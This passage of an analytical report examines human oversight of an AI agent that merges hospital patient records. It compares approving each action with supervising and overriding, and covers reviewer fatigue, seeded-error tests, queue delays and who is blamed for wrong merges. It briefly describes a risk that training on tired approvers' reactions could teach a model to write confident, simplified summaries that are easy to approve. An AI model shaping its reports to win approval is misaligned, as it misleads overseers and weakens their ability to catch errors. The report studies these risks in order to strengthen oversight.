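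Approvers are open to the same bias, but an approval request at least directs their attention to one case, whereas an on-the-loop supervisor has to decide where to look. But a supervisor who doesn't have to click through 50 approvals a day could use that time to examine five suspicious merges properly. Whether she would do so depends on how the hospital designs the job, and the usage data from Claude Code can't settle it.

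Reviewers can tire of periodic review too. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations. The tutors called the task tiring, boring and tedious, and one eventually stopped wanting to read the conversations. They mentioned the task less and less at their weekly meetings.

The tutors were also inconsistent about what counted as a mistake. One objected to a behaviour in one conversation and to its opposite in another. A records office can also be inconsistent, for example if one officer treats a missing middle name as grounds for doubt and her colleague does not.

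Late in the study, Faas and colleagues changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, save some for later, discuss them with colleagues and receive comments on their own feedback. The tutors valued choosing conversations and having contact with colleagues, but they still doubted their impact. The researchers concluded that a better interface can't make up for a missing connection between what overseers report and what the system does next.

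Choosing cases made the tutors' work more stimulating, but it could weaken error detection on records. A supervisor who picks the interesting merges may never open a routine-looking one that joins two different people with the same name and date of birth. Part of her list should therefore be a random sample. The tutor study measured the experience of the work and had no set of known errors to compare the tutors' judgements with, so it can't show how choosing cases affects detection.

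### Does overseeing an agent erode the skill it requires?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less its operator practises, but the operator must still handle the rare and difficult cases, which need practice most.

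Applied to hospital A, the argument would be that the officer learned which small differences matter by comparing files herself before the agent arrived. Now the agent compares them and she reads its summary. She opens fewer files, so her sense of what a false match looks like fades. The agent gets most cases right, so she has little reason to check. When it eventually merges the records of twins, she is less able to see the error than she was before the hospital installed it.

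Training could make this worse, because developers often use people's reactions to improve their models. If they count a tired officer's approval as evidence of success, the model may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve. Those summaries would lead the next officer to check even less.

The decline in skill is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on interviews, developers' accounts of their own experience, and studies of other kinds of work, such as essay writing with a language model. None of this shows whether or how quickly a records officer's detection rate falls. They identify the proposed effect on training as a risk and don't claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

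They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a plan she has to keep track of. This distinction is fair for coding agents, whose plans can run to hundreds of steps, but weaker for merges. An officer can judge each proposed pair largely on its own, and if she opens both files and reaches her own conclusion, she is still practising the skill. She stops practising when she relies on the agent's summary, which can happen in either mode.

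Clearer explanations and fuller logs may only partly solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they help, but note that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader to the agent's view. Hossain and colleagues found that better information reduced unsafe approvals, but their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, which is too short to measure the effects of fatigue or lost skill.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

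The contrast between plans and single actions in Claude Code suggests asking people for fewer, larger approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. A could group its proposed merges by the reason for doubt, so that the officer compares ten pairs with different first names in one sitting. She might then notice that the agent treats "Jan" and "Jane" as the same name, which would be harder to spot one pair at a time.

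Reducing the number of prompts won't necessarily help people catch more mistakes. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. These users blocked 53.9% of those cases, no better than the 59.6% among people who decided on every action. The session was too short for much fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might matter more over a full working day.

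Yan's third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. When a rule sent an overreach request back to them, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that had written no rules. Perhaps they felt that their rules already protected them, though the study wasn't designed to isolate the cause. A hospital that gives its officer both rules and a stream of exceptions should check that she still examines the exceptions.

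To limit fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, task rotation, and shifts that spread high-stakes review over several people. A can't use the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment to decide when a break is due, because approving a coding command is a much shorter task than comparing two patient files. A would have to find its own limit by comparing the share of mistakes its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

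People should also handle some cases from the start. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI help, so that someone in the organisation still understands the work. They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A could do both by giving its officer five random pairs a day and hiding the agent's conclusion on each until she had decided. She would keep in practice, and the disagreements would reveal errors by both her and the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so the hospital may need to explain the extra work to her.

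### How to read a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a mistake that someone plants among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment used one seeded error per tester. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using seeded errors routinely and responding to a miss with a break, a rotation or retraining.

Suppose A plants 20 false merges over a month and the officer catches 12. Her measured detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, but 20 cases leave plenty of room for luck. If her true rate is p, the results of such tests vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/20). The 95% interval contains every value of p for which her 60% lies within 1.96 standard deviations. Its two ends are the solutions of:

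(0.6 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/20

They are 0.39 and 0.78. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the test can't tell the hospital whether she misses a quarter of false merges or more than half. More seeds narrow the range:

| Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

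If she caught 16 of 20 the following month, the hospital couldn't conclude that she had improved, because a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors she missed. Suppose she correctly refused 30 real merges in the same month. If those were 60% of the false merges, there were about 50 in total and she missed 20. At a detection rate of 78%, she would have missed about eight, and at 39%, about 47.

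This estimate assumes that the seeds are as hard to spot as real mistakes. A seed with two different blood groups is too easy to spot and would make her look better than she is. Merges that staff later had to reverse make more realistic seeds, though they leave out errors that nobody noticed. The hospital should also count how many correct merges she refuses, because she could score 20 out of 20 by refusing everything.

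A planted merge must never reach the index that C uses. In in-the-loop mode, the system can discard the planted merge after the officer answers. This is harder in on-the-loop mode, where merges take effect by default. The supervisor's screen would have to show the planted merge as completed while the real index stayed unchanged. The test should also record when she caught it, since a false merge that she finds after three days may already have misled a doctor.

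Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on it. An officer who fears for her job may learn to recognise the seeded errors and pay less attention to everything else. Using the results to adjust workload rather than rank staff would reduce that incentive.

None of the studies by Anthropic, Yan, Hossain and colleagues, or Faas and colleagues compared approval with override on shared records. Yan's study did not test override because overreach went to a person for approval even in the group with automatic review, so nobody had to notice an action that was already under way. A group of hospitals could compare the two modes by seeding errors and randomly assigning each one to an approver or to a supervisor with a hold period. To detect a difference between catch rates of 60% and 40% with reasonable confidence,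 they would need about 100 seeded errors in each mode.

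## How much time does each mode cost?

An officer at hospital A might spend eight minutes comparing two files before she approves a merge. The merge can still take two days, because the request waits until she is at work and then behind other requests. If C's system copies the index once a night and she approves the merge an hour after the copy, C's doctor won't see it until the next day.

Approval adds review time and waiting time, and it can delay later steps. In on-the-loop mode, where a person can override the agent, correct merges avoid most of this time, but someone still has to watch the agent, investigate alarms and repair mistakes.

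### Minutes of reading, days of waiting

Review time and turnaround have been measured separately in secure research environments, where researchers analyse confidential records, such as patient data, without taking them away. Before a table of results can leave, a member of staff checks that it doesn't reveal anything about an identifiable person. This is in-the-loop mode, with a researcher making the requests instead of an agent.

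The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports review and response times for a platform used in health research. Reviewers timed their work on 75 requests between August and October 2022. About 55% of reviews took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. Yet the service answered only 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven.

The turnaround figures cover a longer period than the timings, but reading time can't explain the gap. By late 2022 the service was receiving a little over 40 requests a month, which at half an hour each would occupy one checker for just over 20 hours. Most of the turnaround was probably waiting, for instance over a weekend or until a checker had finished other work.

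The turnaround also ends when the researcher gets an answer, which may be a request for changes. She then has to revise and resubmit the table, so she may wait several times longer than the turnaround before she can use her results.

### How a queue grows

In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, requests can spend longer waiting than being reviewed. Requests arrive at random, at an average of λ per hour, and the reviewer can handle an average of μ per hour when working continuously. Review times vary randomly around an average of 1/μ hours. As long as λ is below μ, the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

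To see why, let ρ = λ/μ, the share of time she is busy, and let pₙ be the share of time when n requests are present. In the long run, the queue grows from n to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back, so λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁. Each share is therefore ρ times the one before, which makes the average number of requests present ρ/(1 − ρ). A new request waits for all of those and then for its own review, at an average of 1/μ hours each. The average total time is (ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1)/μ, which simplifies to 1/(μ − λ).

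If she can review 60 requests an hour, the results are:

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average number present | Average time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 0.1 | 1.1 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 5 | 6 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 29 | 30 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Never settles |

Going from 50 to 58 requests an hour adds 16% to her work, but the average request then takes five times as long to get a decision. At 70 an hour, she would end an eight-hour day with about 80 requests unread.

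One minute is too short to compare two patient files. Suppose A's agent proposes 50 merges over an eight-hour day and A's reviewer spends an average of eight minutes on each. She can review 7.5 an hour and receives 6.25, so the average merge takes 48 minutes from proposal to decision, including the wait for her to start. If each review took ten minutes, the 50 merges would need eight hours and 20 minutes, and the backlog would grow every day.

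In the model, she is always at her desk and requests don't arrive in bursts. An agent that works overnight could submit all 50 merges at 9:00. Working without a break at eight minutes each, she would not finish until 15:40, even though the daily total was within her capacity.

A can shorten the queue by sending her fewer requests. If rules or an automatic reviewer settled most cases and passed her only five of the 58 requests an hour, the average time would fall from 30 minutes to 1.1 minutes. This helps only if those five include the merges that need human review.

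Another option is to add staff. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, extends the model to several reviewers who share one queue. With 58 requests an hour, a second officer as fast as the first would cut the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to 1.3. *SARC* points out that the rule for which cases go to a person largely determines how many requests arrive, so choosing that rule also means deciding how many reviewers to employ.

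The officer could also read faster. If she cut her average review from 60 seconds to 50, the time to decision at 58 requests an hour would fall from 30 minutes to about four. Skimming saves more waiting time when the queue is busier. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models teams that review AI drafts, makes the same point: examining one draft closely delays more of the other work when the queue is congested. A long queue can therefore make her checks less thorough, even before her attention falls late in a long session.

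### Delay from several approvers

Suppose a merge needs approval from A, B and the index operator, and each takes six minutes on average. If they decide one after another, the merge waits 18 minutes on average. If all three start at once, it waits only for the slowest.

In the one-reviewer model, the time to decision follows an exponential distribution, so the average time for the slowest of three decisions can be worked out in stages. On average, the first decision arrives after 6/3 = 2 minutes, the second takes another 6/2 = 3 minutes, and the last takes 6 more, for a total of 11 minutes.

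Asking everyone at once is faster, but if A refuses a merge, B and the operator will have reviewed it unnecessarily. In *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for secure research environments, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) recommend that the second checker review only outputs the first has passed. They also warn that a colleague's approval may make the second checker overconfident.

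These times apply only when everyone is at work. If each of the three organisations staffs its desk for 40% of the week, on independent schedules, all three are available together only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, or about 11 hours a week. Offices that keep the same hours would overlap for up to 40% of the week. The overlap matters most when the three need to discuss a case or when a request expires quickly. Otherwise, each can answer during its own shift, and the merge cannot happen until the last office opens.

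Approval can take weeks in real networks. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses a network called DARWIN EU to study medicines with health data held by 40 partners in 18 European countries. A local board normally has to approve the study plan before a partner's data can be used. According to EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making*, this approval takes between 14 and 78 days, with a median of 23.

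The median study now involves six partners. If each had an even chance of approving within 23 days, independently of the others, all six would do so in only one study in 64. Eight of the 40 partners have avoided most of this delay by giving blanket approval. They no longer need a full new application for every study, because the board doesn't decide on each one individually.

The median DARWIN EU study takes 4.8 months from protocol approval to results. EMA says that fits most regulatory procedures, but regulators sometimes need an answer within weeks. No system that requires approval of each protocol can deliver one that fast, so the evidence may arrive too late for the decision. These boards assess whole research projects, so their delays are a poor guide to how long a hospital would take to approve one merge, but the delays do show how long a network can wait when each record holder decides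 for itself.

A small change can wait as long as a large one if the same staff handle both. Statistics Finland's *Application processing queue* (2026) listed a wait of about four weeks before staff would start on an application for data access. The wait was the same for minor changes, such as adding a user to an existing project, although only four of those were in the queue.

A's agreement with B could set a deadline for B's answer, but a generous one may slow B down. Green and colleagues report that response times at research services tend to rise towards the target the service sets. They advise services to base targets on how long the work takes and to measure delays caused by outside approvers separately. If A recorded only the total delay, it might hire another officer when the merges were waiting for B's answer.

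### Partly automating the checks

The secure research service at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) supports more than 800 projects. DARE UK's *SOAR*, a summary of a trial there, says two people check every output independently before release. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes an attempt to save time by moving to a single level of clearance. Some other services review results once before they are shared within a project and again before publication. Green and colleagues argue that the first review was meant to be light but has become so strict that services now do the work twice.

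Software can do some of the checking. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a tool that replaces the commands researchers ordinarily use to produce their results. When a researcher makes a table, the tool also tests it against the service's rules, such as a minimum number of people in each group. It flags any cell that fails, and a member of staff makes the final decision.

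The Grampian Data Safe Haven, a secure environment in Scotland, ran the tool on outputs from past projects and concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker. Its write-up includes no counts, so it is hard to know how demanding the test was.

Green and colleagues suggest using the tool in place of one of the two checkers. Based on OpenSAFELY's figures, this might save only ten minutes of reading, but it could save a day or more if the output no longer had to wait for a second person. If the remaining checker still reviewed outputs only twice a week, researchers would notice little difference.

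The size of the gain is still uncertain. DARE UK doesn't report a time saving from the ONS trial, which examined whether the service could adopt the tool. UK Data Service is running another trial, due to end in October 2026, to gather evidence on efficiency. Early use has also created work. Green reports that, for its first users, the tool failed on some older versions of statistical software and didn't recognise one common command, which researchers had to rewrite as two steps.

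Any time saving may also be smaller for merges, because a program can count the people in a table cell exactly but can't settle a doubtful match that way.

### The running costs of supervision

Approvals can wait until morning, but on-the-loop mode needs someone available whenever the agent is working, because a wrong merge goes into the index straight away. Covering one supervisor's post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time staff at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A could avoid this by stopping the agent at night, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agent.

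False alarms take up much of a supervisor's time when errors are rare. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 merges a month, of which 20 are wrong, and a matching program flags suspicious ones for the supervisor. It flags 15 of the 20 wrong merges, but also 5% of the 980 correct ones, which is 49. She then has 64 merges to investigate, about three-quarters of which are correct. At 15 minutes each, the investigations take 16 hours a month.

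Then she has to repair the 15 wrong merges. If separating the records and contacting everyone who used them takes two hours per merge, that adds 30 hours. The five errors that the program missed will take longer to repair if no one finds them until other hospitals have used the merged entries for months.

Repairs also hold up other work. In *Queue & AI*, AI help reduces the average human time per task but can still increase the average wait, because some errors escape review and return as long corrections. The standard formula for a single queue with any mix of task lengths shows how. If S is the human time a task takes and E means "the average of", the average wait before work starts on a task is:

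λE[S²] / (2(1 − λE[S]))

Because the formula squares S, a few very long tasks can raise the wait sharply. Suppose an officer receives five possible duplicates an hour. Without an agent, each takes her exactly ten minutes. With an agent, she spends four minutes checking its proposal in 19 cases out of 20, but spends 100 minutes on the other, which needs a repair. Her average time per case falls from 10 minutes to 8.8, while the average wait rises from 25 minutes to about 80.

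If the merges take effect by default, only her overrides have to wait for her. A wrong merge that waits 80 minutes for her attention has about a 49% chance of being read before she starts on it, at the rate of 0.5 reads an hour used earlier for residual harm.

Anthropic says the automatic reviewer in Claude Code uses a small amount of extra computing for each action it checks. Blocking an action also takes time, because the agent has to find another approach or ask the user. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

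That figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms, so it can't show that the reviewer does useful work or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks, though Anthropic presents it as evidence of both. In Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms alone could therefore explain Gusto's figure, although Gusto's sessions may have been quite different from those in the test.

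### The 25% productivity figure

Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, people who use automatic review propose about 25% more sets of code changes. The comparison doesn't show that automatic review caused the difference, because these people or their employers chose to use it.

If developers who already submitted ten changes a month adopted automatic review and those who submitted eight did not, the users would submit 25% more even if the review had no effect on output. People who rely heavily on agents would be especially likely to switch because they get the most prompts. Anthropic reports no control group and doesn't say whether it adjusted for earlier output or type of work.

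The number of submitted changes is an imperfect measure because a developer can raise it by dividing the same work into smaller pieces, and it doesn't show how many changes later needed repair.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its Team plan but left it optional for Enterprise customers for the time being, which may allow a better comparison. If output then rose more among Team users than among Enterprise users, and the two groups had followed similar trends before, that would be stronger evidence that the mode affects output. Randomly assigning users to a mode would provide better evidence still.

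Even if the 25% gain is real, it might not carry over to work on shared records. A developer often waits for the agent she is using, so removing prompts saves her time directly. At hospital A, the benefit of a faster merge goes mostly to patients and to doctors elsewhere.

### When waiting is the danger

Suppose A's file lists a severe penicillin allergy that is missing from B's record of the same patient. A's agent notices the gap while the patient is in B's emergency department, where a doctor will choose an antibiotic in 20 minutes. If the correction needs approval and joins the queue of 58 requests an hour, about 29 others will be ahead of it, perhaps mostly changes of address.

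*SARC* calls human review structurally too slow when the expected wait is longer than the time in which an action can still be undone. A similar test works here, with the doctor's decision at 20 minutes as the deadline, but it must consider the chance of missing the deadline as well as the average wait. In the one-reviewer model, the chance that the reviewer's decision takes longer than t minutes is e^(−t/m), where m is the average in minutes. The correction would miss the deadline 51% of the time with an average of 30 minutes, and about 4% of the time even with an average of six.

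*SARC* proposes four remedies for a queue that is too slow: more reviewers, fewer referrals, a complete ban on the type of action, or refusal by default. The last two would make this case worse, because the doctor would keep seeing a record without the allergy.

Moving the correction to the front of the queue would help much more. The officer would finish her current request and then handle the allergy correction, so it would be done in about two minutes on average. The other requests would wait only slightly longer, as long as urgent cases were rare.

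A priority rule can't help if nobody is at work. A correction submitted at 3 a.m. to an office that opens at 9:00 will wait six hours for approval, even at the front of the queue. A and B would need someone on call, or a rule that shows B's doctor the allergy immediately and marks it as unconfirmed. A warning that belonged to another patient might lead the doctor to choose a less suitable antibiotic, but a missing warning could lead to a fatal reaction.

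## Who answers for a wrong action in each mode?

When a wrong merge harms a patient, asking who is responsible can mean four things: who or what caused the merge, who has to explain it, who deserves blame, and who has to pay. Each question can have a different answer.

Suppose hospital A's agent merges the index entries of twin sisters, Marie and Maria, who share a surname, a date of birth and an address. A doctor at hospital C then prescribes Maria a drug that only Marie takes. The agent's proposal and A's decision to let it propose merges were both causes. The manager in charge of the agent should be able to explain how it reached its conclusion. If the vendor knew that the agent confused twins and didn't tell A, the vendor deserves much of the blame, though a court might still make A pay.

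Software can only fill the role of cause. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable for its actions, so the other three roles always fall to people or organisations. A person or organisation can also be liable without being to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A hospital could therefore owe compensation for a merge even if nobody who worked there did anything blameworthy.

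### The twins' merge in both modes

Under in-the-loop mode, A's records officer receives the merge as the 43rd request of the day. Her screen shows the matching details and describes the different first names as a likely typing error. She has no access to B's file, which mentions a twin, and she approves the merge.

In on-the-loop mode, the same merge takes effect at 9:00 and C's doctor opens the entry at 9:40. The supervisor is investigating another alert and doesn't look at the merge until 11:00.

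| | Approver | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| What did she know? | The surname, date of birth and address matched | Nothing about this merge before 11:00 |
| What could she do? | Refuse, or telephone B | Ask for the entries to be separated, after C had used them |
| What authority did she have? | To consent for A, but not to open B's file | To stop A's agent, but not to change the index herself |
| What evidence remains? | Her name and the time she approved | A log of the merge, with no trace of her |

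The approval record makes the officer look better informed than she was, because it shows her consent without showing what was missing from her screen.

If the supervisor's log shows no override, she may have examined the merge and judged it correct, or she may never have seen it. Baum and Laux observe that a supervisor who deliberately leaves an output alone certifies it, even though she doesn't change it. An ordinary log doesn't show whether she certified a merge or missed it, so A would need to record which merges she opened and what she concluded.

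### The case for a named approver

The argument for approval is that a named officer approves every merge, so A can always say who could have stopped it. The patient knows whom to ask for an explanation, and an officer who expects to give one may check more carefully. Under override, A can show at most that the supervisor failed to intervene, which counts against her only if she had a fair chance to notice the error.

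This argument is good on causation but much weaker on blame, because we can infer little about what people knew from the fact that they were necessary to the outcome. The merge of the twins' records needed the officer's consent, but it also needed the manager who set her quota and the engineer who wrote the phrase "likely typing error".

Sterz and colleagues argue that three of their conditions for effective oversight (power, knowledge and self-control) are also enough to make a person morally responsible. The officer had the power to refuse the merge, but she didn't know about the twin. Her self-control is also in doubt if the work is too monotonous for an ordinary person to keep paying attention. The person named in a full approval log may therefore not meet the conditions for blame.

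### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator for a failure she had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error.

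In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Within about a week, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Investigators examined whether the driver had been watching a video, so she may have deserved some of the blame. Elish objects that the focus on the driver obscured other people who had at least as much control.

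Technical standards can build this bias in. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall. As Elish explains, certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can be found to have failed. A vendor could shift blame to A's officer in the same way by promising only that its agent "requests approval before every merge". The agent would meet that standard when it proposed merging the twins' records, and the error would count as the officer's.

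These operators were monitoring automation or taking over from it, so they were closer to supervisors than to approvers. On-the-loop mode therefore doesn't protect supervisors from unfair blame. Elish also gives an example of approval, in which Tesla proposed in 2015 that drivers sign off on automated lane changes by clicking the turn signal.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't have known about the software error. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A wrong merge may also take months to surface, which gives investigators time to look beyond the officer, but with an approval log they would still find her name first.

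Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her cases show how misplaced blame arises, but not how often it falls on people who approve or supervise an agent's work.

### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most research shows people can't provide the protection these policies expect. As a result, he says, the policies create a false sense of security and reduce the accountability of the vendors and policymakers behind the algorithms.

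At hospital A, the board might reject an agent that gets 20 of every 1,000 merges wrong but accept it if someone has to approve each merge. If the approver caught errors at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's coding experiment, she would stop about three of the 20 and approve about 17, but the board could say that a human had checked each one. After an accident, the inquiry might examine why she approved the merge but not why the board bought the agent.

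Green's point about accountability depends partly on his reading of the evidence. If A's approver caught 19 of the 20, the board would have good reason to rely on her. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed and cite cases in which operators found a system's errors. They also report Green's proposal to require evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do it. A could meet this requirement by running a seeded-error test and publishing the result before the board decides.

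### Conditions for holding her responsible

One reply to Elish and Green is that a hospital can give the officer real control instead of a nominal role. She needs the authority to refuse a merge without being penalised for slowing the work. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers should be able to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back actions that haven't yet taken effect, so that they can meaningfully intervene as well as approve.

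She also needs time to compare the files. At eight minutes each, 100 merges would take more than 13 hours, so an officer with a daily quota of 100 can't compare them properly, and A's managers should answer for the resulting errors. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system should slow down or pause low-priority agents, or the organisation should add reviewers.

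The officer has a duty of her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people in or on the loop must check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. They compare this to a pilot's duty to inspect his cockpit. If he fails to inspect it and later can't avoid a collision, he is responsible because of the missed inspection. If A's officer noticed that she could never see whether a patient had a twin and said nothing, she would share the blame for this merge. If she reported the problem and her manager told her to keep approving, most of the blame would be his.

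Some duties stay with A however good its officer is, because she can't decide which agent to buy, how many reviewers to hire or when the error rate is high enough to withdraw the agent. A named approver can fairly answer for a judgement she had the means to make, but her signature shouldn't settle who answers for anything else.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more general test of "meaningful human control", a demand that began in the debate over autonomous weapons. They set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing, and argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough.

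Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter, and would have acted differently if those facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A's agent may have a similar fault. If it relies on surname, date of birth and address, it will be right about most pairs but treat twins as one person.

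The system under test includes the people who operate it. If the approver would always refuse to merge records belonging to twins, she and the agent together distinguish the twins, even though the agent alone doesn't. An approver who accepts every merge does not prevent any of the agent's errors. A supervisor can correct the agent in the same way, but only for merges she reaches before someone relies on them.

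Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail with a weapon. Its programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen if the vendor's engineers knew about the problem with twins but A's officer, who expected to answer for each merge, did not.

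They call this a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. That description seems too strong for the twins. Engineers who failed to mention a known fault, or a manager who never asked about one, could deserve blame even if neither fully met the tracing condition.

Neither mode guarantees that a system meets the two conditions. Approval can fail both if the officer doesn't understand the agent and accepts whatever it proposes. On-the-loop mode can meet both without anyone deciding on each merge, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the person in control to be close to the action in time or space. They also suggest changing the environment, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes so that the cars never meet cyclists. Similarly, a manager who understands the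 problem with twins could bar the agent from merging people with different first names at one address. He might have more control over that error than an approver who sees 50 requests a day.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that how reliable a system must be to pass the test depends on its purpose and setting, so A would still have to decide whether 20 wrong merges in 1,000 is too many.

### When no hospital has the whole history

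A's officer can answer for A's consent, but she may have no authority over B's record and can't explain what happened at C. The evidence is also scattered. A has the proposal and approval, the index operator knows when the merge took effect, B has the note about the twin, and C's log shows when the doctor opened the entry. Reid and colleagues call it a broken attribution chain when investigators can't join such records across organisations.

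Even a complete history may not show one decisive mistake. Suppose B's clerk misspelt Marie's name, the operator set a low threshold for matches, A's agent proposed the merge, and C's system dropped a label marking the link as unconfirmed. Each step might have been harmless without the others. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and recommend assigning accountability to particular roles in advance. A's manager for the agent could then be responsible for explaining any wrong merge the agent proposes, whichever step mattered most.

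The history is also useless if it records the wrong actor. If the agent logs in with the records office's shared account, the operator can't tell its actions from the officer's. Each running copy of the agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to a named owner at A.

Reid and colleagues propose three remedies for use across organisations:

- A shared identity system lets any hospital check which organisation stands behind an agent.
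- A tamper-evident log lets participants detect whether someone has altered an entry. One common design stores a digest of each entry in the next, so a change to an old entry no longer matches what follows.
- Each participant signs the record of what its own agents did in its own systems.

A signature here is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. If A signs the entry "officer approved merge of records 17 and 52 at 15:10", the signature proves that someone with A's key signed those words and that nobody has changed them since.

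An entry signed with A's key doesn't prove that the approval happened, as Reid and colleagues stress, or that the officer read the evidence. It also can't show that the records describe one person or that A had authority over B's record. If someone stole the key, the entry doesn't prove that A made it.

Signatures also can't reveal what a participant left out. C could sign a log in which every entry was true but the 9:40 lookup was missing. The operator's log would expose the omission if it showed the index sending the entry to C at that time, so investigators need to compare the two logs. If C's doctor then printed the page for a colleague, no other organisation would have a matching record.

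These remedies also need a shared technical base. Reid and colleagues warn that vendors' identity systems may not work together, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

### What a decision record should contain

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. For a merge in either mode, the chain should include the agent's identity and owner, the version of each record it compared, its evidence, the exact change, and the rule or permission that allowed it. The fields about the person depend on the mode:

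| Subject | In-the-loop mode | On-the-loop mode |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The approver and her authority at that moment | The supervisor on duty, or a note that nobody was |
| Information | What her screen showed, and which files she could open | The alerts she received, and which merges she opened |
| Decision | Approved, refused or expired, with a reason for any refusal | Overridden, reviewed and left alone, or not reviewed |
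| Timing | When the request arrived, when she opened it and when she answered | When the merge took effect, when she opened it and when any override took effect |
| Workload | Requests she had answered that day and those still waiting | Merges running and alerts open at the time |
| Aftermath | Whether the merge matched what she approved, and who later used it | Who used the merge before the override, and who received a warning |

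The workload field protects the officer because it shows whether she had time to do the job. The record should link to a saved version of each patient file instead of copying it, since a log full of medical details would be another disclosure risk.

Hospitals can test their records before an accident happens. Reid and colleagues suggest sampling completed cases and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. A reviewer from B who took no part in the merge would be a good choice, because she couldn't fill gaps in the record from memory.

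### What the hospitals must agree in advance

The hospitals' agreement has to specify who may stop the agent. A can shut the agent down, but A's office may be closed when B notices the twins. The agreement could let the operator suspend the agent's access to the index whenever a member reports a serious error. It could also require the operator to review the suspension within a day, so that one member can't block A's work indefinitely.

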